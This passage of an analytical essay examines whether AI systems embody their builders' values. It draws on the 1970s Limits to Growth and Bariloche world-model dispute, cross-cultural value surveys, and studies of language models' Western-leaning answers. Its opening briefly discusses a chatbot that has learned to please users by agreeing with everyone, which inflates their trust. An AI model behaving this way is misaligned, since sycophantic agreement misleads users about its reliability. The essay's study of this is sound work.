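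The user also needs evidence that the similarity is real. Suppose that a chatbot which shares someone's values would agree with them on a question with probability $a$, and one which doesn't would agree with probability $b$. If the user starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, then after one agreement the chance that the chatbot shares their values is

$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, this probability is 75%, and after five independent agreements it is over 99%. But a chatbot that has learned to please its users agrees with everyone, so $b$ is also 0.9 and the probability stays at 50% however many times it agrees. Eder and colleagues found that such agreement still increases users' trust. A careful user could therefore learn more by asking for a recommendation before revealing their own view.

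Even when a model really does share its users' values, the similarity can do harm if it stops them from checking its answers. Park and colleagues cite an earlier finding, by several of the same researchers, that people who agree with an AI's conclusion examine its reasoning less. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how bad a mistake would be. If it gets the facts wrong 10% of the time, and a check would catch the mistake, then checking is worthwhile whenever a mistake would be more than ten times as bad as the effort of checking. This is true whether or not the AI shares the user's values. If anything, factual mistakes from a like-minded adviser deserve more attention, because users are likely to find them plausible.

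Relying less on an AI isn't always an improvement, either. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the chart wrote texts that were less alike. That helps if they wanted to describe their own family's holidays, but for a request for leave, the standard phrases may have been what they needed.

### Months of use, and other countries

None of the AI experiments lasted much more than half an hour, while people may use the same chatbot for years. Under the two-route version of the theory, competence should matter more to users as they see more of an adviser's results. Twyman and colleagues describe a survey in which people's confidence depended more on past performance when they were familiar with the risk. However, the students in their own experiment still favoured like-minded advisers after 16 rounds of immediate feedback, and most chatbot users get much less feedback than that.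 For example, somebody who turns down a promotion on a chatbot's advice never learns how the job would have gone. The theory also allows that people may forgive an adviser's mistakes more readily if they trust its motives. Twyman and colleagues looked for this effect and did not find it, but even slight leniency might add up over years of use.

The samples are also narrow for a claim about societies with different values, since they consist mostly of students and paid online participants in Britain, the United States and Switzerland. Mehrotra and colleagues had participants from several continents, but too few from any one culture to compare them. Only Gao and colleagues recruited enough people to compare two very different countries, but their Indian participants had to be fluent in English.

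The comparison between Indians and Americans fits poorly with the idea that people use what shares their values. Gao and colleagues describe language models as tending to express Western values, so we would expect Indians to rely on the AI less than Americans did. Over the whole experiment, though, the AI supplied 44% of the Indians' text and 18% of the Americans', a gap about twice as large as the effect of showing people the AI's values. The Indian participants may have used the AI so heavily, without sharing its values, because they found writing in English harder or simply liked AI more.

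## What it means for two societies' values to conflict

Gao and colleagues compared Indians and Americans as two groups with different values. The argument about AI also compares groups, but on a larger scale, since its fourth premise is that users' values often differ from builders' values across sociopolitical boundaries. Such a difference matters for a model only if it calls for different behaviour in the same case. Both flood towns, with thresholds of 0.10 and 0.25, want silence at a forecast of 0.05 and the siren at 0.40. If 4 of the next 100 forecasts fall between the two thresholds, the towns will want different things from the model in those 4 cases.

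### Five disagreements with one name

People use "conflicting values" for at least five situations, and a modeller has to respond to each differently.

Two groups may hold the same values but rank them differently, as the two towns do. An adjustable threshold is enough to serve them both.

Two societies may also use one word for different things, as Drake's modellers and businessmen did with "service". When a benefits program asks about a claimant's "family", its designers may mean parents and children, while the claimant also counts grandparents and cousins. A clear definition usually solves this.

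Sometimes the disagreement is about facts. A town that stays put because it trusts its flood wall may have the same priorities as a neighbouring town that evacuates, and an engineer's inspection could lead them to agree.

People also have values that they won't trade for anything else, which psychologists call sacred or protected values. Suppose that sending floodwater across an old burial ground would save 30 houses, and the descendants of the people buried there refuse, and would still refuse if it saved 300. No finite cost $F$ or $M$ in the threshold formula represents their view, so the modeller has to rule out flooding the burial ground before the calculation starts.

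A government and its people can also want different things. If the ministry wants to protect the port and the residents want to protect their homes, a builder who asks what "the country" values will get two answers, and can't decide which one to follow by measuring those values more accurately.

### Two models of the world

A dispute from the 1970s involved all five. The Club of Rome, an international group of businessmen, academics and civil servants, sponsored a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study the long-term future of the planet. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) reported the results. The team's model, World3, linked population, agriculture, industrial capital, natural resources and pollution, using averages for the whole world. The team ran it forward under various assumptions, without optimising anything, and looked for assumptions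 under which no collapse occurred.

In the model run where growth continued as before, population and industry collapsed within a hundred years. *Major Global Modeling Studies*, a 1982 chapter from the US Office of Technology Assessment, describes further runs with twice the resources, "unlimited" nuclear power, strict pollution control, higher crop yields or perfect voluntary birth control. No combination of these changes delayed the collapse beyond 2100.

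Limiting growth did prevent it. In one run, births equalled deaths from 1975, industrial capital stopped growing in 1990, and industry used a quarter as many resources for each unit of output. Average income settled at about $1,800 a person, three times the world average then and half the American one. A more gradual version of these policies worked if it started in 1975 but not if it started in 2000.

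The Club presented early results in Rio de Janeiro. According to *Major Global Modeling Studies*, the mostly Latin American audience reacted very negatively. They thought the predicted crises had already arrived for two-thirds of humanity, and that a world in equilibrium would keep its present inequalities. In its commentary printed with Meadows and colleagues' report, the Club says its Rio meeting produced questions and criticisms but "no substantial disagreement". The Club dates the meeting to 1971 and the Latin Americans date it to 1970, but these are probably the same meeting. If so, the Club missed a conflict so serious that the Latin Americans spent years building a rival model.

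In *Catastrophe or New Society?*, Herrera, Scolnik and colleagues (1976) describe that rival, the Latin American World Model. They built it at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina and said openly that it was not value-free. In the preface to Bruckmann's *Latin American World Model* (1976), the proceedings of a conference on the project, Herrera adds that anyone who projects current trends forward is taking a position too. That is only partly fair, because someone can predict that a trend will continue without approving of it, and the MIT team made its prediction in order to stop the trend.

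The Bariloche team wanted to show that the world had the resources for an egalitarian society, with no private ownership of land or factories, where production served needs instead of profit. Their model divides the world into four regions: the developed countries, Latin America, Africa and Asia. Each relies mostly on its own resources. For every year from 1980, the model divides labour and capital among food, housing, education, capital goods and everything else to maximise life expectancy at birth. The provision of any basic need cannot fall below the previous year's level.

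The team had considered maximising national income, as economic planners usually did. They chose life expectancy instead because it reflects how people live and avoids the need to decide how many school places are worth one house.

Under these policies, Latin America could meet everyone's basic needs by 1992 and Africa by 2008. Asia would run out of farmland in the middle of the 21st century, but Herrera and colleagues thought that left enough time to find a solution. They concluded that all of humanity could reach an adequate standard of living in little more than a generation. *Major Global Modeling Studies* points out that Asia could do this only with an effective population policy and considerable aid.

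Their most striking result concerns inequality. They counted a region's basic needs as met once its poorest fifth had enough. Suppose an average income of $G$ is sufficient when everyone has an equal share. If the poorest fifth receives only a proportion $q$ of all income, the average has to rise to

$$G \times \frac{0.20}{q}.$$

In the richer part of South America $q$ was 4%, so the required average was five times as high, at about $4,035 instead of $807. For Latin America as a whole, the team estimated that keeping the existing distribution would delay the goal by about 50 years.

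The factor of five follows arithmetically from the decision to judge an economy by its poorest fifth. Someone who judges economies by average income would see no delay. The figure of 50 years also depends on the team's factual assumption that the economy would grow equally fast under either distribution. Many economists would dispute that, whatever they think of equality.

### Which differences were about values

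The clearest factual dispute was over resources, which World3 treats as a limited stock. Herrera and colleagues replied that mineral reserves grow as technology makes poorer ores worth mining, and that the labour and capital needed to produce minerals in the United States had been falling since 1890. They therefore assumed that raw materials and energy would cost about the same until 2060, and that societies could control pollution at a reasonable price. They also assumed that productivity would rise by 0.5% to 1.5% a year, depending on the sector. Their optimism depended heavily on a forecast about technology. In a run where technical progress faded out by 2000, the economies of Africa and Asia collapsed.

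The MIT and Bariloche teams' dispute over growth was mostly about facts, while their dispute over equality was mostly about values. If both teams had agreed that resources were plentiful and pollution was cheap to control, the MIT team would have lost most of its case for stopping growth, but the Bariloche team would still have wanted equality. If both had agreed that resources were scarce, the Bariloche team would have had even more reason to share them, since an equal society could meet basic needs with far less output.

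People can also agree on the facts and want opposite things. Melsted, Mody and Roberts describe the Club de Dakar, founded in Africa in 1974, which, like the Bariloche team, rejected physical limits to development. But the club wanted private capital to pay for industry, while the Bariloche team wanted to abolish private ownership of the means of production.

The teams' basic values were closer than their quarrel suggests. Meadows and colleagues wanted a world that met everyone's material needs and gave each person an equal opportunity, and they thought everyone probably wanted a long, healthy life. Both books quote John Stuart Mill in support. The teams differed over what should come first. Meadows and colleagues suggested planning for at least 70 years, a newborn's expected lifetime. Herrera and colleagues thought it absurd to ask people near starvation to worry about the distant future.

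Some of the disagreement was about what words meant. The MIT team saw the catastrophe as a future collapse, while the Bariloche team saw it as the hunger, illiteracy and early death that most people in poor countries already faced. The Rio audience took "equilibrium" to mean that the poor would stay poor, but Meadows and colleagues meant that total population and capital would stay constant, and they wrote that incomes could become more equal. This wouldn't have satisfied their critics, though, because a model that averages the whole world can't show whether the poor catch up.

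The Bariloche team accepted family planning by educated and informed people but rejected compulsory birth control, direct or indirect, in all circumstances. The MIT team's first stable run sets births equal to deaths from 1975, regardless of how governments might achieve this. A later run assumes that couples want two children on average and have perfect contraception, which the Bariloche team could have accepted more easily. The two teams also disagreed about what lowers birth rates. The Bariloche team thought it was mainly better living conditions. Birth rates calculated from factors such as housing, food and schooling had a correlation of 0.90 with actual birth rates, though the team warned that this did not establish a cause.

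It is also doubtful whether the two models represented two societies. The Bariloche team were scholars who had not polled Latin Americans, and the MIT team included people from India, Iran and Turkey. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the military dictatorship that took power in Argentina in 1976 persecuted several of the Bariloche foundation's researchers, and at least one disappeared. A builder who wanted to respect "Argentine values" that year would have had to choose between the values of the military government and those of the people it was arresting.

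The models also had different users. *The Limits to Growth* greatly influenced public debate, but planners could do little with a single average for the world. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, had an expanded version of the Bariloche model, and its 1976 conference adopted "basic needs" as a major target of development. *Major Global Modeling Studies* reports that by 1982 the Bariloche model was by far the most popular global model among scientists and decision makers in the Third World. *Latin American World Model* (Grondona, 2025) traces the model's influence on later debates.

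This fits the claim that shared values help a model succeed, if success means being used. But the Bariloche model also gave results for separate regions, and it projected a decent life for people in poor countries within a generation. Officials might have welcomed those results whatever the modellers' values were.

### How researchers compare values across countries

To find out whether whole populations differ, researchers need to ask many people in many countries the same questions. That requires a list of values that people everywhere recognise. Milton Rokeach wrote an earlier survey with 36 values, but Schwartz (1994) quotes him as saying that nobody could yet claim they were universal.

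Shalom Schwartz's theory has ten basic values, arranged in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are usually compatible. Values on opposite sides conflict, so somebody who pursues power will often have to give up some universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

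In *Studying Values* (2011), Schwartz explains that he later developed a separate theory for the values on which societies differ. Patterns among countries need not match patterns among the people within them. Countries that drink more wine might have longer lives on average, even if the heavier drinkers in each country die younger. In *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?*, Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues note that Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist, found four dimensions of values that distinguish countries but no matching dimensions among individuals. If a country scores high on one of Hofstede's dimensions, it doesn't follow that any particular citizen does.

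The questions in Gao and colleagues' experiment come from the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and is best known for its map of the world's cultures. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, placed 65 societies on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. The two axes account for about 70% of the variation between countries on ten questions. Sweden is near the secular, self-expressive corner, while the United States is more traditional than most rich countries.

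That 70% concerns differences between national averages and doesn't measure how much the citizens of each country differ from one another. The map also mixes values with circumstances. Two of the five questions behind the survival axis are about how happy people are and whether they think most people can be trusted. Someone who is unhappy and distrustful may have the same priorities as a Swede but live in a country with much worse policing.

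*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to measuring what people want a machine to do. Visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill, choosing, for example, between two elderly passengers and three children crossing the road. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Visitors' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues sorted countries into three groups with different patterns of preference. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the group that included Japan, China and many Muslim countries than in the other two. The preference for sparing humans over pets was weaker in the group that included much of Latin America.

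These differences are real, but they may not require programming cars differently in each country. Suppose 80% of people in one country and 60% in another would spare a child over an old person. A car that followed the majority would spare the child in both. Two people chosen at random, one from each country, would disagree 44% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6$). Two people from the second country would disagree 48% of the time ($2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$). A randomly chosen person from the second country is therefore slightly more likely to agree with a stranger from the first country than with one from their own.

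The experiment also revealed a conflict between official policy and popular opinion. A German government commission had ruled in 2017 that self-driving cars must not choose between people by age or other personal features. The commission treated people's equal worth as non-negotiable, but most visitors to the site were willing to compromise on it.

### Who answers, and in what words

Hofstede's dimensions came from about 117,000 questionnaires that IBM employees filled in around 1970. McSweeney (2002), in *Hofstede's Model of National Cultural Differences and Their Consequences*, points out that some of the national samples were very small. In Pakistan, 37 employees answered the first survey and 70 the second. Hofstede's defence was that IBM staff in different countries had similar jobs and the same employer, so the remaining differences between them had to be national. McSweeney replies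 that this assumes what Hofstede needed to prove, namely that all Pakistanis share the same national culture and that a few dozen office workers can therefore reveal it.

The other studies have different weaknesses. Schwartz's survey relied heavily on students and teachers. The Moral Machine's visitors had internet access and chose to take part, and those who gave demographic details were mostly young, university-educated men. The World Values Survey does much better because it tries to sample each country's whole adult population, but people may not tell an interviewer what they think if their government punishes dissent.

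If the word for "freedom" or "obedience" has more positive connotations in one language than in another, translation can create a false difference in values or hide a real one. People in some places are also more likely to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Strack and Dobewall separated this tendency from people's values in European Social Survey data from 33 countries. They were responding to an earlier finding that Schwartz's circle fits "somewhat less well in less developed societies". If the circle fits badly in a country, a gap between that country's scores and Sweden's may partly reflect how people read the questions.

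### Differences within a country

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, asked how much countries disagree about which values matter most. They combined three sets of data covering about 169,000 people: Schwartz's survey of students and teachers in 67 countries, a shorter questionnaire for representative samples in 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey in 62 countries. In all three, they found more agreement than disagreement across countries. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence. Only conformity values seemed likely to be part of a culture's shared outlook, because people agreed on them within countries but differed between countries. They also ruled out the explanation that people in different places were just using the rating scale differently.

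Other researchers have put figures on the variation. If $B$ is the variance of national averages and $W$ is the variance of individuals around their own country's average, the share of all variation that lies between countries is

$$\frac{B}{B+W}.$$

*National Culture and Human Resource Management* (Gerhart and Fang, 2005) estimated that differences between countries account for only 2% to 4% of the variation in individuals' values in Hofstede's data. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies and estimated that about 20% of the variation is between countries and 80% is within them.

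Even when differences between countries account for 20% of the variation in a value, individuals' scores overlap a lot across countries. If one country's average is a standard deviation above the typical country's, another's is a standard deviation below, and individuals in both follow a bell curve, a random person from the lower country will outscore a random person from the higher one about 24% of the time. If differences between countries account for only 4% of the variation, that rises to 39%.

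This weakens the fourth premise but widens the problem. If most variation in values lies within countries, a builder who designs for a typical compatriot will misjudge many people at home. An AI system that fails because its users' values differ from its builders' should then fail often in its own country too, and only somewhat more often abroad.

Broad survey questions probably understate some conflicts. Swedes and Egyptians may value family about equally and still disagree sharply about whether homosexuality is ever acceptable. That disagreement is irrelevant to a model that plans bus routes, but it will come up often for one that advises teenagers about relationships. Agreement on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that two societies want the same behaviour from a model.

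### The average citizen

A builder who adjusts a model to match a foreign country's average survey scores may fail to suit its people, even if the survey is perfect. If half the population rates the importance of tradition at 2 out of 10 and the other half at 8, the average is 5, a rating nobody gave.

When a task involves several values, a model that gives the majority answer on each can still differ from most people on at least one. Suppose 60% of a country takes the majority side on each of five unrelated questions. Only $0.6^5$, or about 8%, would take it on all five, so the model's answers would differ from those of the other 92% at least once. In practice opinions tend to go together, so the share who take the majority side on all five would usually be higher than 8%, but it could still be far below half.

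A model's users may also differ from the national population. If 80% of a country's people lived in villages and rated tradition at 8, while the other 20% lived in cities and rated it at 4, the national average would be 7.2. But if three-quarters of the model's users lived in cities, the average among users would be only 5. A builder who adjusted the model from 5 to 7.2 to match the national average would move it further from most of its users.

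## Whose values language models express

Before builders can adjust a system to its users, they have to know what values it already expresses. The flood team can look up the threshold in its model, but a chatbot has no setting that shows how it weighs a teenager's privacy against a parent's worry. Researchers have to ask it questions and interpret the answers.

This is one of several differences between AI assistants and the models that Drake, Fleischmann and Wallace, and King and Kraemer studied. The third premise of the argument about AI relies on both being models in the same sense, so it matters which of these differences undermine the comparison.

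### From flood models to chatbots

A flood model has one purpose, while people use the same assistant to fix code, write to a landlord and decide whether to leave a marriage. A user and a builder need to share only the values that bear on the task, so they may agree enough for the assistant to help with code but not with the decision about the marriage. This difference is the biggest weakness in comparing assistants to single-purpose models. Studies of single-purpose models may help predict how an assistant will do on a particular task, but not whether it will succeed as a whole.

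Builders of assistants also don't know their users. The professor in Drake's most successful project had been to sea, like the clients, and could guess what worried them. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't rely on shared experience in this way. Its situation is closer to Heeks's cases, in which designers worked for distant strangers, than to projects where modellers and clients met for months. Not knowing the users makes the older evidence less relevant, but it is no reason to expect fewer mismatches.

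An assistant's behaviour can also change within a conversation. Rosemary couldn't alter her system's attitude to risk, but someone who tells a chatbot that they are retired and hate losing money may get a different answer. Where this works, the builder's values don't have to match the user's in advance, so failure is less likely than the argument suggests. But users have to notice that something needs correcting, and many products that use a language model, such as an email program that finishes people's sentences, don't let users instruct the model.

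Finally, builders choose only some of an assistant's values, and it learns the rest from text and people's ratings. This weakens the first premise, that a model carries its makers' values, more than the third. A patient who finds medical advice too cautious has the same problem whether an engineer chose the caution or the model learned it from websites.

The comparison therefore holds fairly well for a specialised system like Watson for Oncology and less well for a general assistant.

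### How the values get in

*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) distinguishes putting values into a system explicitly, by writing them down as rules or formulas, from doing so implicitly, by letting the system pick up patterns from data. Assistants acquire values in both ways.

Most of the implicit learning comes from text. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022) examines what went into GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. English is the first language of about 5% of the world's people, but it made up about 45% of the internet and 93% of GPT-3's training text. About half of humanity wasn't online. Still, training on the English-language web exposes a model to both sides of nearly every English-language argument, and later training strongly affects which side its answers favor.

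In one common form of later training, people compare pairs of answers and the builder trains the model to produce the kind that people prefer. This can make the model treat everyone the way a narrow majority prefers. If 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, a model that learns to maximise its ratings may be blunt with everybody. The result also depends on who the raters are. Johnson and colleagues describe an early OpenAI project that adjusted GPT-3 with a small set of texts chosen for their values. Of the people who evaluated the results, 74% were white and 77% were between 25 and 44.

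Builders also write principles for their models, and a standard one is that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that somebody has to decide what counts as harm. A parent who thinks smacking teaches respect and a parent who thinks it is abuse can both ask for a harmless assistant but mean different things by "harmless".

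Companies add filters, standing instructions and refusals to their models, and some of these policies come from governments. Haslett and colleagues note that China requires its language models to embody "socialist core values". Models can also acquire values from other models. Companies sometimes train a cheaper model on the answers of a more expensive one, and OpenAI has alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's models. If so, a Chinese model may have indirectly acquired some of its values from raters hired by an American company.

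Research on making language models behave in socially desirable ways is often vague about its goals. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on the subject. Annotators labelled the behaviour each paper aimed for, based on its title and abstract, and the most frequent label was "underspecified". Many of the papers also did not define whose judgement of desirable behaviour they were using.

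### One question, worked through

Most researchers measure a model's values by giving it a survey that people have already answered. One question in the World Values Survey, for example, is whether freedom or security matters more. Johnson and colleagues report that 69.5% of Americans chose freedom and 28.3% chose security, while 51.2% of Australians chose freedom and 46.5% chose security.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compare a model with a population by measuring the distance between their answers. For options with no natural order, they use

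$$d(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|,$$

where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of each group that chose option $i$. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two groups have no answer in common. With only two options, it is just the gap between the shares choosing freedom, which is 0.187 for Americans and Australians. (For scales that run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", they use a measure that counts how far along the scale the answers would have to move.)

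If a model gives "freedom" a probability of 60%, researchers can take its most likely answer, which will always be "freedom", or ask it 100 times and let the answers vary.

| How researchers take the answer | Share for freedom | Distance from Americans | Distance from Australians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest answer only | 100% | 0.289 | 0.476 |
| 100 varied answers | 60% | 0.111 | 0.076 |

The model looks more American by one method and more Australian by the other. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) used the World Values Survey in five countries and found that the choice between these two methods also significantly affects results with real models.

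The Australians were divided, so a model that always answers "freedom" can't match them. The models that gave one answer where physicians were divided had the same problem. The model's distance from the Australians is 0.476, and no other fixed answer would make it smaller.

### The first tests

Johnson and colleagues tested GPT-3 by asking it to summarise texts in several languages that expressed clear values. It summarised part of Australia's firearms law as a warning about lost liberties, and Angela Merkel's speech welcoming refugees to Germany in 2015 as a case for limiting immigration. The researchers ran each test three to five times. In nearly every set of runs, at least one summary changed the values of the original, often towards views that are common in the United States according to the World Values Survey.

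The firearms case is striking, but others look more like misunderstanding. GPT-3 summarised a passage by the French feminist Simone de Beauvoir as a call to rape, which is not a mainstream American view. It also garbled a speech by Malcolm X, an American. It summarised some texts faithfully, including one by Tarana Burke, who founded the #MeToo movement, and a Colombian Indigenous manifesto. The study showed that a model could replace a text's values with others, but it used hand-picked texts and few runs, so it couldn't show how often this happened or whether the replacements were especially American.

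Johnson later re-examined the raw data and rewrote the paper, which appeared in a journal in March 2026 under a title that calls the evidence "exploratory". In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) also describes a survey-based test of PaLM, a Google model from 2022. On whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours, PaLM's answers were closest to those of Russians and Vietnamese and furthest from those of the Dutch, so the model evidently didn't express Western views on every subject.

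Most of the first comparisons with international surveys found that models' values were closer to Western ones. Haslett and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Atari and others, in which OpenAI's models answered the World Values Survey more like people from countries culturally close to the United States. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) describes an exception, a study by Masoud and others in which GPT-4's answers to Hofstede's questionnaire matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones.

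### Models from China and the United States

If models took their values mainly from the country where they were built, Chinese models should answer like Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues tested ten Chinese and ten American models with a questionnaire about moral concerns and 19 items from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. They asked each model every question 20 times and compared its average answers with those of individual Chinese and American people.

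All 20 models answered more like the Americans. On the World Values Survey items, their similarity to Americans was higher than their similarity to Chinese people by about 0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1. Being made in China narrowed that gap by only 0.03. The Chinese models even rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did. (Five models refused to answer some items, such as the one on abortion, so the researchers left them out of this calculation.)

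On the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. The method may therefore make almost any set of answers look a little American, perhaps because the Chinese participants disagreed more with one another. Haslett and colleagues checked this and found the tilt much larger in every model than in the Chinese average. The models' tilt toward American answers is therefore probably real, but the moral questionnaire exaggerates it.

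They can only guess at the causes because companies keep their training data secret. English text and training on other models' answers are both plausible causes. They also suspect that the emphasis on harmlessness contributes, because the American participants and the models gave especially high ratings to statements about not hurting others. The Chinese participants rated those statements about average.

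Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models Hofstede's questionnaire, which asks about things like bosses and job security. Five of the models, including GPT-5 and two from DeepSeek, matched the United States most closely of the six countries compared. The DeepSeek models were furthest from China. But Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, came closest to Iran, and so did GPT-4. Meta and OpenAI are unlikely to hold Iranian views about management, so the results may reflect quirks in how a model uses a rating scale as well as any values it has.

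Wedgwood and colleagues asked more recent models 101 questions from the World Values Survey: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They compared the answers with those of people in 13 countries. The average distance was between 0.31 and 0.36. Part of that distance was unavoidable because the researchers took only one answer to each question in each condition.

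When the prompt mentioned the user's country, the models' answers moved by about 0.16 on average, but they ended up at most 0.04 closer to the answers of people in that country, and Qwen's ended up slightly further away. For three of the four models, asking in the local language instead of English also moved the answers slightly further from those of people who speak it.

### Do models reflect their creators' ideology?

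In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures instead of giving them questionnaires. They used the six official languages of the United Nations and prompts as simple as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked how positively the writer seemed to view the person. Using political tags attached to each figure, such as support for the European Union, they could see which causes a model's descriptions favoured.

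Both the language of the prompt and the region of the builder affected how favorably models described public figures. Western models were more favorable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minorities than models from Arab countries were. Chinese models prompted in Chinese were less favorable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than American models prompted in English, and more favorable to Soviet and North Korean leaders. That comparison changes both the language and the builder, so it overstates the effect of the builder alone.

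Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures than Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which was relatively favourable to defenders of national sovereignty. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's favoured central planning, while Alibaba's was more favourable to figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was serving the domestic market and Alibaba an international one. If so, Alibaba's model may reflect the values of its expected customers more than those of its creators.

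The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its title. The researchers compared models with one another and with the regions they came from, but they didn't ask any creators what they believed or try to identify causes. The results could arise because a company builds in its staff's opinions, obeys its government or responds to its market. For example, an engineer in Beijing who privately admires an imprisoned activist may still help build a model that describes the activist unfavorably.

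These findings and those of Haslett and colleagues can both be right, because Chinese models can differ from American ones and still be closer to Americans than to Chinese people. The two sets of findings also cover different subjects. Governments and companies have strong reasons to control what a model says about Hong Kong, and much weaker ones to check what it says about casual sex. A reasonable guess is that deliberate policy shapes the answers that governments and companies monitor, while shared text and training methods shape most of the others.

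### Do the surveys measure anything?

All this assumes that a model has views stable enough to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested that assumption on five leading models with 180 survey questions. They reversed the order of the answer options, or had the model reply with a number instead of words. Neither change affects what a question means, but the answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries on the same questions, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a four-point scale, a, shift of that size is roughly equivalent to a third of the answers moving one step in the same direction. Reversing the options could therefore change which country a model's answers appear to match.

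Khan and colleagues also revisited a finding by Mazeika and others that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. They too found unequal preferences when they forced the model to choose between countries. When they added the option of having no preference, GPT-4o chose it every time.

These results are a serious problem for any study that relies on one format, but less so for the general finding of a Western tilt. Random instability would push some models towards China and others towards the United States, but Haslett and colleagues found all 20 on the same side. This isn't conclusive, because the models learned from similar text and may all react to a question's format in the same way. Repeating the study with the options reversed would help.

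*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) acknowledges that people's answers also depend on how a question is presented, but argues that trivial changes shouldn't drastically alter a model's answers. Khan and colleagues compared the shifts in models' answers with the differences between countries. They didn't measure how much people's answers shift when the options are reversed, so we can't say how much less stable the models are than people.

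Models' concrete decisions may be steadier than their opinions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave models five versions of each task. Across versions, their scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% of the average, but their decisions in described situations varied by only 2.5%. Khan and colleagues, however, found that decisions can be unstable too. When models judged job applicants' cover letters, asking them for reasons before the rating changed which cultural style they favoured. Asking for reasons is more than a change of format, though, because reasoning can also change a person's mind.

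The result about the value of lives can also be read as a reason to take GPT-4o's forced choices seriously. Its neutral answers are reassuring if it is chatting about ethics, but a program that has to rank patients for a single hospital bed has no neutral option, so its forced choices are what matter. Such trade-offs also reveal more about values than ratings do, because a rating doesn't require giving anything up.

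Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, raises the deeper objection that values arise in social life and lose their meaning when researchers reduce them to numbers. A ten-point rating of divorce leaves out how a divorce affects two families in a particular village. This is a good reason not to treat a score as a description of a culture. *GYROval* (2026), a test with 225 questions in English and Russian, includes a similar disclaimer that its scores describe a model's answers to those questions, not the culture of the country where the model was built. But a user who asks a model whether to divorce still gets an answer, and it is fair to ask whose advice that answer resembles.

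### Indian and American writers

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment on how a model affects the people who use it, which surveys of models can't show. The participants, 60 Indians and 58 Americans, each wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. They were randomly assigned to write alone or with GPT-4o, which suggested ways to finish their sentences.

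The abstract reports that Americans gained more efficiency from the AI, but the times don't show this.

| | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Indians** | 278 seconds | 180 seconds | 35% |
| **Americans** | 232 seconds | 161 seconds | 30% |

The Indians saved slightly more time, but the difference between the groups could easily be chance. The claim about efficiency is based on another measure, writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. Two people who both write 0.3 words a second score 0.10 if they accept three suggestions and 0.05 if they accept six. The Indians accepted more suggestions, so their lower score doesn't show that the AI helped them less.

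Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians had to edit the suggestions in 63.5% of texts, compared with 59.4% for Americans. With only 144 Indian and 116 American texts, a gap of four percentage points is well within chance. They call the difference significant, but they tested it by drawing repeated samples from the same texts and counting each sample as new data.

The evidence of a change in style is better. On a measure of similarity that runs from −1 to 1, Indian and American texts scored 0.48 without the AI and 0.54 with it. The AI also made texts within each country more alike, so some of this increase reflects a general loss of variety. But it moved Indians' writing towards unaided American writing more than it moved Americans' writing towards unaided Indian writing. A program that guessed each writer's country was right for 90.6% of texts written without the AI and 83.5% of those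 written with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%, only slightly better than the 55% it would have scored by always guessing "Indian".

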